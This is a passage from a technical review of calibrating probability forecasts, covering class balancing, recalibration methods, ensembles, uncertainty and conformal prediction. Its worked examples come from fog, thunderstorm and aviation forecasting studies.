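| True chance of fog | Days | Score after balanced training | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 15% | 1% |
| 10% | 150 | 67% | 10% |
| 60% | 50 | 96% | 60% |

A dispatcher who applies a 5% threshold to the uncorrected scores loads alternate fuel every day and pays $500,000 instead of $180,000. The uncorrected scores rank the days in the same order as the corrected ones, so the error does not change the AUC.

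A balanced model's score of 50% corresponds to a true probability equal to the base rate. Anyone who acts when such a model scores fog above 50% is therefore using the base rate as a threshold. In the example, the base rate is 5.3%, which happens to be close to the airline's 5% threshold. The long-haul operator, with a 30% threshold, needs a score of 88% before acting. The gap between score and probability widens as events become rarer. For an event that happens in 3 cases out of 1,000, a score of 90% corresponds to a probability of only 2.6%.

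Vahid Yousefnia, Bölle and Gerz (2023), in *A machine-learning approach to thunderstorm forecasting through post-processing of simulation*, derive the formula for any mix of events and non-events in the training data. If a fraction t of the training cases are events, the odds need a further factor of (1 − t)/t, which is 1 when the classes are balanced. The base rate must be that of the days on which the model will be used. The resampling must also preserve the distribution of conditions within foggy days and within clear days, which random undersampling does but SMOTE does not.

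### Does balancing help?

Liu compared the resampling methods on data sets with 1.9 to 70 ordinary cases for every event. Liu trained random forests and boosted trees on the resampled data and tested them on cases with the original frequencies, repeating everything with ten random seeds. The averages were as follows.

| Training data | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| Events repeated | 0.064 | 0.863 |
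| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
| Ordinary cases discarded | 0.186 | 0.839 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.848 |

Undersampling harmed calibration the most, raising the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395 on the data set with the rarest events. Liu attributes this to the small sample, since undersampling left only about 50 training cases, and cites a control trained on about 50 balanced cases, which had an ECE of 0.397. But the control was balanced too, so its error could come from either the lack of data or the false base rate. A model that learned nothing from balanced data would give every case a 50% probability, and with events in 1.4% of cases its ECE would be 0.486, so the false base rate could account for most of the increase.

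Liu also applied the base-rate formula to boosted trees trained with SMOTE, but the ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.096, while a correction fitted to real outcomes cut it to 0.026. Liu hypothesizes that SMOTE changes what the events look like as well as how common they are. The table fits this hypothesis, because SMOTE raised the average ECE by less than 0.01, far less than a full shift to a 50% base rate would. The formula was therefore correcting for a shift that had mostly not happened.

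In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on ten medical data sets with 605,842 patients and event rates from 1.9% to 34.9%. They retrained published risk models on balanced data but tested them at the original event rates. The median Brier score worsened by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the resampling method, and the AUC generally did not improve. A boosted-tree model for undiagnosed diabetes had an AUC of 0.83 with or without undersampling, but undersampling raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184. Since 4% of these people had diabetes, a constant forecast of 4% would have scored 0.038.

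Andersen and colleagues did not recalibrate their models, so their results show only the harm of using uncorrected scores from models trained on balanced data. The evidence conflicts on how much harm remains after recalibration. Andersen and colleagues describe 2025 simulations by Carriero and others in which such models overestimated risk and standard recalibration did not fully correct them. In Liu's experiments, one recalibration step was enough, and the recalibrated models beat the untreated ones. However, Liu recalibrated only the SMOTE models, so the comparison does not show that SMOTE followed by recalibration beats recalibration alone.

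A developer who wants more warnings can usually lower the threshold instead of resampling the data, as Andersen and colleagues recommend, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the technique, reports that SMOTE's gains shrink when researchers use strong models and tuned thresholds. From a random sample of 300 applications, it also estimates that 37% resample the data before splitting it into training and test sets. The test set then has the same false base rate as the training set, so a reliability diagram can look perfect for a model that will overstate every risk in service.

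### Fitting a correction to past outcomes

The base-rate formula corrects one known fault. Other methods estimate the correction from calibration data, which are past cases that have a score and a known outcome and were not used in training. The methods described here never give a lower probability to a higher score, so none of them can correct a wrong ranking.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve,

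p = 1 / (1 + e^−(As + B)).

A computer searches for the A and B that give the best logarithmic score on the calibration data. With A = 2 and B = −5, for example, fog scores of 2.7 and 0.4 become 60% and 1.5%. Fitting only two numbers takes little data. The curve is right if the scores of foggy days and of clear days follow bell curves of equal width, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. It can even make a good model worse, because no choice of A and B leaves already calibrated probabilities unchanged.

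Replacing s with its log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), removes that last fault, because A = 1 and B = 0 then leave the score unchanged. Setting A = 1 and B = ln(b/(1 − b)) gives the base-rate formula. Log-odds also nearly correct the forecasts of 0.5%, 4% and 30% made when the true probabilities are 1%, 10% and 60%. With A = 1.125 and B = 1.38, those forecasts become 1.0%, 10.0% and 60.5%.

Beta calibration adds a third number and needs scores between 0 and 1:

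p/(1 − p) = e^k × s^m / (1 − s)^n.

Here m mainly adjusts the lower end of the scale and n the upper end, so the method can correct a model that is overconfident about fog but not about clear weather. Any logistic regression program can fit it, with ln s and −ln(1 − s) as the two inputs. The method leaves a score of exactly 0 or 1 unchanged, whatever the values of k, m and n. Random forests produce such scores whenever all their trees agree completely, so the developer has to move them slightly away from 0 or 1 before fitting.

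Temperature scaling, a common choice for neural networks, divides the log-odds by a single fitted number, T. A T of 2 turns 99% into 91% and 10% into 25%, which suits an overconfident network. With several categories, the method divides each category's score by the same T before converting the scores to probabilities. Fitting one number takes less data than fitting several, but temperature scaling cannot move a forecast from one side of 50% to the other. It therefore cannot correct for training on balanced classes, which may require turning 67% into 10%.

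Isotonic regression assumes only that fog does not become rarer as the score rises. It uses the same merging algorithm as Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan's reliability diagrams. Each merged group's frequency of fog becomes its probability. For example, if six days in order of rising score have outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means fog, the third and fourth days are merged and the probabilities are 0, 0, ½, ½, 1, 1.

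This freedom requires a lot of data and is riskiest at the ends of the scale. Every day that scores below the lowest-scoring foggy day in the record gets a probability of exactly 0%. If 8 fogs fall at random among the 800 low-risk days, about 90 of those days get 0%, though their true chance is 1%. The short-haul operator, who should load the extra fuel when the chance of fog is at least 0.5%, would leave it off on all of them.

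Venn-Abers prediction, a relative of conformal methods, reduces this problem by running isotonic regression twice for each new day, first with that day added to the record as clear and then with it added as foggy. The new day's fitted value is p₀ in the first run and p₁ in the second, and the gap between them shows how much one more outcome could change the estimate. If the 90 lowest-scoring days in the record were all clear, a new day that scores below them gets p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 1/91, or 1.1%. A user who needs a single number can take p₁ − (p₁² − p₀²)/2, which is also 1.1% here.

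On average over many data sets, the true probability lies between the average p₀ and the average p₁. This guarantee assumes that new days resemble the recorded ones, so it fails when the climate or the model's inputs change. The method also takes more computing, and with few events the interval can be too wide to base a decision on.

*Random forest calibration* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2025) examines how much data each method needs, using artificial data with known true probabilities and calibration sets from 2% to 100% of the size of the training set. Of the methods described here, beta calibration needed the least data to reach a stable low error, followed by Platt scaling, Venn-Abers prediction and isotonic regression. Isotonic regression did poorly with little data but well with a lot. No method beat a random forest whose settings, especially tree depth, had been tuned beforehand, and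 on 30 real data sets the tuned forest matched or beat the recalibrated ones. Tuning is therefore worth trying first for random forests, but boosted trees and neural networks may behave differently.

### Choosing the calibration data

A correction fitted to the training data will be unreliable on new days, because a model that has partly memorised its training days gives them scores near 0 and 1, and almost all of those scores match what happened.

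Setting days aside for calibration avoids this but uses up events. If the airline in the worked example sets aside 300 of its 1,000 days, they will include only about 16 fog events. With so few events, the airline can estimate the overall level of the forecasts only to within a factor of about 1.6, so Platt scaling or beta calibration makes more sense here than isotonic regression.

Cross-validation uses every day in the record for both training and calibration. The developer divides the record into parts, for example five, trains a model on four, scores the fifth, and repeats until every day has a score from a model that was not trained on it. Random forests can produce such scores with less computation. Each tree is trained on a random draw that leaves out about 37% of the days, so the trees that were not trained on a given day can score it. Shaker and Hüllermeier cite an earlier comparison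 in which calibrating on these "out-of-bag" scores generally worked better than using a separate calibration set.

Whatever the method, the calibration data must contain events at their natural frequency and should come from a later period than the training data. A random split can put 3 January in the training set and 4 January in the test set, with the same stagnant air over the airport on both days. The test then measures how well the model fills gaps in a winter it was trained on, but the dispatcher needs forecasts for future winters. It is safer to train on the earliest years, calibrate on the next, and test on the last.

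### Drift and re-fitting

A calibrated model does not stay calibrated if the world or its inputs change. *Real-Time Go-Around Prediction* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites FAA figures showing that go-arounds (landings that crews abandon on the approach or just after touchdown) rose from 0.3% to 0.4% of arrivals at 30 major US airports between the fiscal years 2017–19 and 2021–22. The model in *A Decision Support System for Safer Airplane Landings* (Midtfjord, De Bin and Huseby, 2021) used Norwegian runway inspectors' reports as inputs, and those reports had become more accurate. Inspectors came within one category of the measured braking conditions 77% of the time in an early study covering three winters, and 87% of the time over the ten winters from 2009/10.

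The simplest check is to add up the forecast probabilities and compare the total with the number of events. Chance alone should rarely move the count more than about 2√Σp(1 − p) from that total, summed over all the forecasts. In the worked example, a year of forecasts adds up to 19 expected fogs, and any count from 13 to 26 is unremarkable. The check would take years to detect a 25% rise in fog, but only about three months to detect the same rise in go-arounds at a large airport that has about 64 a month. Bad weather makes go-arounds cluster, so an alarm needs somewhat wider limits than the formula gives.

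The correction should be the smallest one that fixes the error. If the forecasts predict too many or too few events overall but still rank cases as well as before, re-fitting B in Platt scaling is enough, and it needs the fewest events. If high forecasts have become too high and low ones too low, A needs re-fitting as well. The classifier needs retraining only if its AUC has fallen. Frequent re-fitting on a short record is harmful, because the corrections start to follow chance variation in the data.

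Re-fitting is also dangerous when people act on the forecast in ways that change the outcome. Carrying alternate fuel has no effect on fog, but a warning of a slippery runway can lead the airport to treat it. If the next aircraft then brakes normally, the warning is recorded as a false alarm. Re-fitting on such records would lower the forecasts until the warnings stopped. Midtfjord and colleagues' model had a related problem. Sand on the runway raised its estimate of slipperiness, probably because airports put down sand when the runway is already slippery.

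### Calibration in aviation studies

Ding and colleagues built a neural network that estimates a flight's probability of a go-around at every half nautical mile over the last ten nautical miles before the runway. The data covered 585,680 arrivals at New York's JFK airport in 2019, 2022 and 2023, including 2,302 go-arounds, or 0.39%. With probability cut-offs between 0.47 and 0.63, depending on the distance, the model caught 86% to 93% of the go-arounds, and 34% to 60% of its warnings were correct. It was right on at least 99.7% of flights, but a model that never warned would have been right on 99.6%.

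These figures probably overstate performance on new flights, because Ding and colleagues chose the cut-offs on the test flights. They also shuffled all the flights before splitting them, so a test flight could have landed minutes after a training flight, in the same wind and traffic.

They did not report a calibration check, but their results allow a rough one. If the scores were calibrated, flights with a score of 0.47 or more would go around at least 47% of the time. About one nautical mile from the runway, only 34% of them did. The share of correct warnings was below the cut-off at 17 of 19 distances, so the high scores overstate the risk. (The published results for the twentieth distance repeat those for the first.)

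The training method distorts the low scores as well. To give rare events more weight, Ding and colleagues used focal loss, which gives a score s a penalty of −0.95(1 − s)² ln s if the flight goes around and −s² ln(1 − s) if it lands. Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule, and for a flight with the average risk of 0.39%, the expected penalty is lowest at a score of about 11%. A picture of the planned display shows one flight with a go-around probability of 11%, which could be the score of a flight with only average risk.

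Recalibration would have been easy, because the validation flights included 460 go-arounds, enough to set the overall level of the probabilities to within about 10%. Ding and colleagues later adapted the model to other airports, including San Francisco, and reported similar accuracy. They plan to use more data and more detailed inputs and to change the network, but their plans do not include calibrating its probabilities.

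Midtfjord and colleagues had a better starting point for calibration, because they trained boosted trees on the natural frequencies with the logarithmic score, which is proper. They used 200,508 landings at Oslo over ten winters and classed 5,163 of them, or 2.57%, as slippery. The model's AUC was 0.948. With a cut-off of 2.57%, it caught 92% of the slippery landings and correctly cleared 85% of the others, compared with 78% and 89% for the runway inspectors. At the inspectors' hit rate of 78%, the model correctly cleared 94% of the non-slippery landings. These results are good evidence that the model ranks landings well, but they don't measure calibration. The comparison used ten-fold cross-validation, so the model's training data nearly always included some landings later than those it was tested on.

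Setting the cut-off at the base rate treats one missed slippery runway as being as bad as 38 false alarms. Midtfjord and colleagues chose this cut-off to account for the imbalance in the data, not to reflect how harmful each kind of error is, though they point out that users can move it. It produced 33,603 warnings, of which 14% were correct.

Midtfjord and colleagues propose a display that would make the scores harder to use. It rescales the probabilities so that the base rate appears as 50%, which brings back the distortion of balanced training that their model had avoided. In their example, the display shows airport staff a 60% probability that the runway is slippery. The paper does not give the rescaling formula. If it multiplies the odds, the model's original probability is 3.8%, and if it is linear on each side of the base rate, the original probability is 22%. An airport with a 10%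 threshold would treat the runway only in the second case.

Recalibration could not fully correct for mislabeled outcomes. A landing shows how slippery the runway is only if the crew brakes hard enough to use all the available grip, and in 96% of the landings the crew did not. Midtfjord and colleagues labeled all of these landings non-slippery, though they acknowledged that some probably took place on slippery runways. Even a model perfectly calibrated to these labels would therefore understate how often the runway is slippery. The team planned a separate method for this problem, as well as tests at other airports and forecasts some hours ahead.

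Vahid Yousefnia and colleagues did check the calibration of SALAMA, a neural network from the German Aerospace Center that estimates the probability of a thunderstorm from 21 quantities in a weather simulation, such as humidity and cloud ice. A thunderstorm here means lightning within 15 km and 30 minutes, which occurred in 2.1% of the test cases. When they trained the network on data with thunderstorms at their natural frequency, it predicted "no thunderstorm" every time. This was probably a fault, even though a calibrated forecast of a rare event may seldom pass 50%, because the version trained on balanced data gave reliable probabilities close to 1 after correction. Undersampling also did little harm, because the balanced training set still had 400,000 cases.

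Vahid Yousefnia and colleagues then drew the reliability diagram with and without the base-rate formula. Without it, the network severely overestimated the risk of thunderstorms at every level. A score of 92% on the balanced scale corresponded to a true probability of only 19%. The formula removed nearly all of this error, and they left the rest uncorrected. The resulting forecasts were reliable near 0% and 100% but otherwise slightly too low below 60%. For a simpler model that used only simulated radar echoes, forecasts above about 20% were still too low after the formula was applied, so they fitted an additional straight-line correction on separate data.

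Their test was stricter than a random split of cases, because they put each whole day in either the training or the test set. They started each day at 08:00 UTC, when lightning was rarest, so that one storm could not appear in both sets. But they assigned the days at random within the summer of 2021, so the test is weak evidence about other summers and no evidence about winter, when the 2.1% base rate would be wrong.

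*Inferring Thunderstorm Occurrence from Vertical Profiles of Convection-Permitting Simulations* (2024) presents a later version of the network that uses the whole vertical profile of the simulated atmosphere, and again includes reliability diagrams. In its case studies, the new version removed many of the original network's false alarms, including a wide band over France and south-western Germany where no lightning followed. Recalibrating the old scores could not have produced this gain in resolution.

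The original reliability diagram covers simulations no more than two hours old. SALAMA does not take the age of the simulation as an input, so it gives an eleven-hour forecast the same probability as a one-hour forecast with the same simulated weather. The older simulation has had more time to diverge from the actual weather, so a correction fitted to fresh simulations will leave the longer-range forecasts overconfident.

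## Ensembles and the sources of forecast uncertainty

SALAMA uses a single weather simulation, which doesn't indicate how far the real weather may differ from it. Weather services estimate how large that difference may be by running an ensemble, a set of simulations with slightly different starting conditions or models. Forecasts can also be uncertain for other reasons, some of which require different methods.

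### Uncertainty that data can and cannot remove

Suppose a fog model forecasts a 10% chance of fog on two evenings. The first resembles 2,000 evenings in the model's archive, 200 of which were followed by fog. The second has an unusual wind direction and resembles only ten, one of which was followed by fog. A longer archive would leave the first forecast close to 10%. The remaining doubt is aleatoric, meaning it comes from chance and more data of the same kind would not remove it. A longer archive might move the second forecast to 3% or 20%. That extra doubt is epistemic, meaning it comes from limited data or a wrong model.

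The boundary depends on what the forecaster measures. If the airport installed a mast that recorded humidity at several heights, the 2,000 evenings might split into some with a 2% chance of fog and others with a 30% chance. The boundary also depends on where new data come from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) describes a case in which a hidden coin determines the outcome in one region, but all the training data come from another, where the coin has no effect. More data from the training region never reduce the uncertainty about the region where the coin matters, but a single observation there removes it. Similarly, a model trained on summer flights may learn nothing about winter from a million more of them.

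*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers have used the two terms for too many different quantities. It instead defines uncertainty as the loss a decision maker expects after choosing the best action, and the reducible part as the amount by which new data is expected to lower that loss. For the airline with a 5% threshold, the uncertainty is $100 when the forecast probability is 1% and $500 when it is 10%, because the dispatcher can cap the expected loss at $500 by loading fuel.

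### From ensemble members to a probability

An ensemble typically has 10 to 50 simulations, called members, which forecasters treat as equally likely. The simplest probability is the share of members in which the event happens, so fog in 2 of 20 members gives 10%.

This raw count would be overconfident even if the ensemble were perfect. Suppose that on each day in the worked example, each of 20 members independently shows fog with that day's true probability, which is 1%, 10% or 60%. On average, 1,000 days would look like this.

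| Members with fog | Raw probability | Days | Actual frequency of fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 673 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 5% | 173 | 3.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 55 | 7.9% |
| 3 or more | 39% on average | 99 | 35% |

A dispatcher who applies the 5% threshold to the raw count loads fuel whenever at least one member shows fog, and pays about $247,000, nearly as much as with the point classifier ($255,000). A dispatcher who has checked the record loads fuel only when at least two members show fog, and pays about $215,000. The remaining gap between this and the $180,000 for calibrated probabilities comes from having only 20 members.

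Real ensembles are worse, because their members share the same model's flaws and tend to be too similar. *Parametric model for post-processing visibility ensemble forecasts* (2023) describes bias and underdispersion (too little spread) as typical problems of operational ensembles. Few weather centres produce ensemble forecasts of visibility, and these are far less reliable than ensemble forecasts of other weather variables.

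Statistical post-processing uses past forecasts and observations to correct both faults. In one common method, ensemble model output statistics, the forecaster fits a probability distribution whose centre depends on the average of the members and whose width depends on their spread. Suppose 20 members forecast an average tailwind of 7 knots with a standard deviation of 1 knot, and the crew cannot land with a tailwind above 10 knots. Probably none of the members would exceed the limit, so counting them would give a chance of zero. On a bell curve, the limit is three standard deviations above the average, and the chance of exceeding it is 0.1%. If past errors have been twice as large as the spread suggested, the correct standard deviation is 2 knots and the chance is 6.7%.

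Visibility needs different treatment because observers report it in fixed steps. *Statistical post-processing of visibility ensemble forecasts* (2023) treats it as 84 categories and uses a regression model or a neural network to give each a probability. Adding up the probabilities of the categories below a landing minimum gives the chance that visibility will be too low to land.

*Enhancing multivariate post-processed visibility predictions utilizing CAMS forecasts* (2024) notes that methods that correct each quantity separately often lose the correlations between them. If this happens when each airport's forecast is corrected on its own, a dispatcher would have good probabilities of fog at the destination and at the alternate, but not of fog at both at once.

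Post-processing can also produce probabilities without an ensemble. Hamill (2026), in *High-resolution Calibrated Probabilistic Hourly Precipitation from a Deterministic Forecast*, trained a neural network to turn one simulation into a chance of no rain and a distribution of rain amounts for each 4-kilometre square of the United States. The forecasts were highly reliable. Hamill trained a separate version of the network for every third hour of lead time, so it could account for errors that grow with lead time, which SALAMA cannot do.

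### The SALAMA 1D ensemble experiment

The German Aerospace Center tested how much an ensemble improves SALAMA 1D, the later version of the network that uses the whole vertical profile of the atmosphere. Vahid Yousefnia, Bölle and Metzl (2025), in *Increasing NWP Thunderstorm Predictability Using Ensemble Data and Machine Learning*, used ICON-D2-EPS, the German weather service's 20-member ensemble for Central Europe. Its grid spacing of about 2 kilometres is fine enough to simulate thunderstorms directly. Members differ in their starting conditions, some model settings and the weather entering at the region's edges.

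They had trained the network on single ensemble members from the summers of 2021 and 2022, using forecasts no more than two hours old. They ran it separately on each of the 20 members and averaged the probabilities.

Vahid Yousefnia and colleagues tested on only the even days of July and August 2023, because they had monitored the training on the odd days. For each lead time from 0 to 11 hours, they drew 100,000 random combinations of place and time and checked them against recorded lightning. For the single-member forecast, they scored all 20 members separately, which gave two million cases per lead time.

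*Inferring Thunderstorm Occurrence from Vertical Profiles of Convection-Permitting Simulations* estimates the base rate from earlier summers by computing the frequency of thunderstorms in each July and August from 2018 to 2022 and resampling the ten values. The estimate is 1.93%, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.69% to 2.16%. The base-rate formula that corrects the network's scores uses this estimate.

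The ensemble average had a higher Brier skill score than a single member at every lead time, and its 11-hour forecast was as skilful as a single member's 5-hour forecast. This six-hour gain is relative to a randomly chosen member, not to a single forecast post-processed for each lead time. The 100,000 cases come from only 30 days in one summer, although Vahid Yousefnia and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole days when they calculated their uncertainty bands.

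Machine learning added a separate benefit. A simple comparison forecast, based on the share of nearby grid points with strong simulated radar echoes, lost skill faster with lead time than the network's forecast, with or without ensemble averaging.

### Why averaging raised resolution but not calibration

At a lead time of 0 hours, the single-member forecasts were perfectly calibrated, and the ensemble average was slightly less well calibrated at high probabilities. The ensemble average had higher resolution at all lead times, by enough to outweigh the loss of calibration. Both results follow from averaging forecasts based on different information.

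Suppose that half of all evenings are humid, half are calm, the two are independent, and fog forms only on evenings that are both. One forecaster measures only humidity and gives a 50% chance of fog on humid evenings and 0% on dry ones. Another measures only wind and gives 50% on calm evenings and 0% on windy ones. Both are calibrated. The average of their forecasts is 50% on evenings that are both humid and calm, 25% when only one condition holds, and 0% when neither does. The average separates foggy evenings from clear ones perfectly, but it is underconfident, because the correct probabilities are 100% when both conditions hold and 0% otherwise. Its Brier score is 0.094, better than the 0.125 for each forecaster alone.

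*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) proves that averaging tends to widen forecasts in this way, and *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) credits the result for yes-or-no events to Ranjan and Gneiting in 2010. Averaging can still improve calibration when the individual forecasts are overconfident, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022). This probably explains why the two versions of SALAMA 1D were about equally reliable at longer lead times, where the single-member forecasts had lost their initial accuracy. Recalibrating the averaged probabilities separately at each lead time could correct the remaining miscalibration.

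Most of the ensemble's gain came from probabilities below 50%, and its forecasts near 100% contributed less skill than the single members' forecasts did. This pattern suits an airline that acts at a 5% probability better than a user who acts only when a storm is nearly certain.

Vahid Yousefnia and colleagues also derived the size of the gain. With p for the forecast and y for the outcome, the squared difference in the Brier score is p² − 2py + y². If the members are statistically interchangeable, averaging them changes only the p² term, by reducing the variance of p. Let σ² be the variance of one member's probabilities, γ the covariance between two members, N the number of members and g the base rate. Then

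gain in Brier skill score = (N − 1)/N × (σ² − γ) / (g(1 − g)).

If the members always agreed, γ would equal σ² and the gain would be zero. At 0 hours, γ was about 0.85σ². With 20 members, the factor (N − 1)/N is already 0.95, so adding members would increase the gain by at most about 5%. Cutting the correlation from 0.85 to 0.70 would double the gain, provided that the individual members got no worse. The formula matched the measured gains closely, but Vahid Yousefnia and colleagues estimated σ² and γ from the same test data, so the match mainly confirms that the members are interchangeable.

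### StormScope's reliability

Newer systems generate ensembles without a physical weather model. StormScope, from NVIDIA and US government storm researchers, is a generative neural network trained on satellite, radar and lightning observations. It uses the past hour's observations to produce possible continuations in ten-minute steps, starting from different random noise for each ensemble member. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (Pathak, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compares StormScope's 16-member forecasts with those of the Warn-on-Forecast System (WoFS), a physics-based US ensemble for severe storms, using 929 forecasts from March to August 2025.

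Thirty minutes ahead, StormScope detected 75% of areas with at least moderate to heavy rain, compared with 47% for WoFS. Of its warnings, 75% were correct, compared with 55% for WoFS. StormScope's probabilities were also closer to the observed frequencies at every level, but both systems overestimated the probabilities. StormScope's ensemble members became too similar as the lead time grew, and its advantage over WoFS had nearly disappeared by three hours.

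Pathak and colleagues describe StormScope as well calibrated, but a user with a fixed threshold should recalibrate it first. They corrected WoFS's rain intensities using 200 forecasts from 2024 but did not correct StormScope, so its calibration can probably be improved. The test covered only about 60 days, which meteorologists had picked for their severe-weather potential, so it does not show how often StormScope raises false alarms on quiet days.

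### Conflict probabilities from wind ensembles

An ensemble can also be used to calculate the probability that aircraft will come too close together. Controllers must keep aircraft at the same altitude at least 5 nautical miles apart, and an error in the wind forecast changes when each aircraft reaches a crossing point. *Data-Driven Probabilistic Methodology for Aircraft Conflict Detection Under Wind Uncertainty* (de la Mota, Cerezo-Magaña and colleagues, 2024) studied three simulated flights near the Canary Islands, using 300 wind forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

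They calculated the trajectories of one pair of aircraft under each of the 300 winds. The pair came too close in 2 cases, a probability of 0.67%. They then reduced the winds to four random variables, used these to estimate a smooth distribution of the distance between the aircraft, and obtained a probability of 2.6%. They treat anything above 1% as high risk, so the pair counts as high risk only under the second method.

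de la Mota and colleagues consider the higher figure more accurate, because a raw count ignores near misses. That is a good reason to prefer a fitted distribution in general, but one encounter cannot show which figure is calibrated. The average distance was more than three standard deviations above the 5-mile limit, which on a bell curve would put the risk below 0.14%, so the 2.6% depends heavily on the shape of the fitted tail. The number also moved with the number of variables, from 1.5% with three to 2.7% with five. A record of many encounters would settle the matter.

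### Uncertainty inside a neural network

A weather ensemble varies the weather but not the network that interprets it. To vary the network, developers can train several copies from different random starting weights and compare their outputs. Monte Carlo dropout uses a single network and switches off a random selection of its units on each of many runs. A Bayesian neural network replaces every weight with a probability distribution and draws new weights for each run. In all three methods, the average of the outputs is the forecast, and their spread is a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

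That scatter can be a misleading measure of uncertainty. Young proves that when training steers every copy towards the same answer, the scatter shrinks to zero even if the true uncertainty stays large. In experiments, the scatter fell a thousandfold while the uncertainty did not change. When the copies fit a fixed data set exactly, the scatter reflects their random starting weights, and doubling the scale of those weights quadruples the variance across copies. Developers therefore need to check the scatter against outcomes, as they would any other score.

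Förster and Fricke (2024), in *Probabilistic Prediction of Estimated Time of Arrival*, compared such methods on arrivals at Phoenix. Controllers use predicted arrival times to sequence and space aircraft, but they cannot tell from a single predicted time how much margin to leave. Förster and Fricke trained four models on flights from 1 to 16 August 2022 and tested them on flights from 22 to 28 August. The score below is the Brier score summed over all possible arrival times, and lower is better.

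| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Mixture density network | 16.29 |
| Quantile regression forest | 16.59 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 17.38 |
| Bayesian neural network | 21.86 |

The winning model, a mixture density network, outputs the positions, widths and weights of several bell curves in a single run. Their weighted sum is the predicted distribution of arrival times. In the August test, its prediction intervals were slightly too narrow. Its predicted uncertainty grew with the aircraft's altitude and speed, which are highest far from the runway, but hardly varied with the weather.

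Förster and Fricke then applied the same model to flights from the first week of December. It underestimated its uncertainty, and the true arrival times fell outside its intervals far more often than stated. Training on more August flights would probably not have helped, because the model lacked data on winter flights. A mixture density network learns how much arrival times vary in its training data, but it has no separate measure of how unfamiliar a new case is. Dropout and Bayesian networks are meant to provide one, but Förster and Fricke tested only the mixture density network on the December flights.

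One proposal is to penalize underestimated uncertainty more than overestimated uncertainty during training. This would make the model safer for controllers who use its intervals directly, but its probabilities would no longer be calibrated. A user with a cost-based threshold would do better to build the caution into the threshold.

### Acting on an uncertain probability

Suppose the dispatcher has two fog models. Tonight one gives a 3% chance of fog and the other 12%, and their records give no reason to prefer either. The airline's threshold of 5% lies between them. Flying without alternate fuel has an expected cost of $300 if the first model is right and $1,200 if the second is, or $750 on average. Loading the fuel costs $500 in either case, so the dispatcher should load it.

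The $750 is the mean probability, 7.5%, times the $10,000 loss. Since the expected cost rises in proportion to the probability, a user who minimises average cost needs only the mean to make a single choice. A firm forecast of 7.5% would lead to the same decision. If past forecasts showed that the 3% model was four times as likely to be right as the 12% model, the mean would be 4.8% and the dispatcher should leave the fuel off, even though the risk might be 12%.

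A plain average is appropriate here because only one of the competing models is right. When forecasters each hold part of the evidence, like the two who measured humidity and wind, the average of their forecasts needs to be recalibrated.

The range matters when the dispatcher can find out more, but it justifies a search for information only if it crosses the threshold. A dispatcher who knew which model was right would leave the fuel off at 3% and load it at 12%, at an average cost of $400, so that knowledge is worth up to $100 a flight. If the models had given 6% and 9%, the mean would still be 7.5%, but the dispatcher would load the fuel either way and the knowledge would be worth nothing.

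If the uncertainty is about which model to trust, comparing the two on past evenings like this one could help. Waiting for new observations reduces the uncertainty about tonight's weather, and the possible gain is larger. A dispatcher who knew for certain whether fog was coming would pay for fuel on only 7.5% of such evenings, or $37.50 on average, which saves $462.50. Delaying the decision makes sense if a later forecast would capture enough of that saving to cover the cost of the delay.

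The range also matters when the same error recurs. The long-haul operator, with its 30% threshold, would fly without the fuel whether the probability of fog was 3% or 12%. Over 100 such evenings, a well-established probability of 7.5% implies about 7 or 8 encounters with fog, and the number would usually fall between 2 and 13. If the two models disagree in the same way every time, the operator should expect about 3 encounters or about 12, depending on which model is right. The average loss is $75,000 whether the 7.5% is well established or is the average of two conflicting models, but a small operator may care a great deal about the chance of losing $120,000.

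The range can come from the ensemble itself. *Estimation of ambiguity in ensemble forecasts* defines ambiguity as uncertainty in the forecast probability and attributes it to the limited number of members and imperfect simulation of the sources of error. One of its two estimation methods repeatedly draws random members from the ensemble and recalculates the probability. This captures the effect of having few members but not a fault that all of them share, so the range can be too narrow.

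Some researchers reject averaging altogether when forecasts disagree. Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025), in *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, point to a growing body of work that argues against relying on expected utility alone in such cases. A safety limit would need to specify whether it applies to the mean or the upper figure. If a regulator allowed flights without alternate fuel only when the chance of fog was below 10%, the long-haul operator would meet the limit on the mean of 7.5% but fail it on the upper figure of 12%, and would then have to spend $3,000 on fuel.

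## Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Förster and Fricke's arrival-time intervals were slightly too narrow in August and far too narrow in December. They came from the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, so they were only as reliable as the model. Conformal prediction instead uses a model's errors on past cases to build a prediction set, which is a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a stated frequency, called its coverage. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the sets are larger. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik published the first version in 1998, according to Zeni, Fontana and Vantini's *Conformal Prediction* (2020).

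### Split conformal prediction

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and n calibration cases not used in training. The user chooses a miss rate α, such as 0.1 for 90% coverage, and then takes four steps.

1. Choose a misfit score, a number that is larger the worse an outcome fits the model's prediction. For a predicted time or temperature, the usual choice is the size of the error.
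2. Compute the misfit score of the true outcome in each calibration case.
3. Sort these scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new case, put into the set every possible outcome whose misfit score is no higher than that value.

Suppose an airport has a model that predicts arrival times and a record of its errors on 99 flights. For α = 0.1, the airport takes the 90th smallest error, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that error is 80 seconds and the model predicts that the next flight will land at 14:20:00, the prediction set runs from 14:18:40 to 14:21:20.

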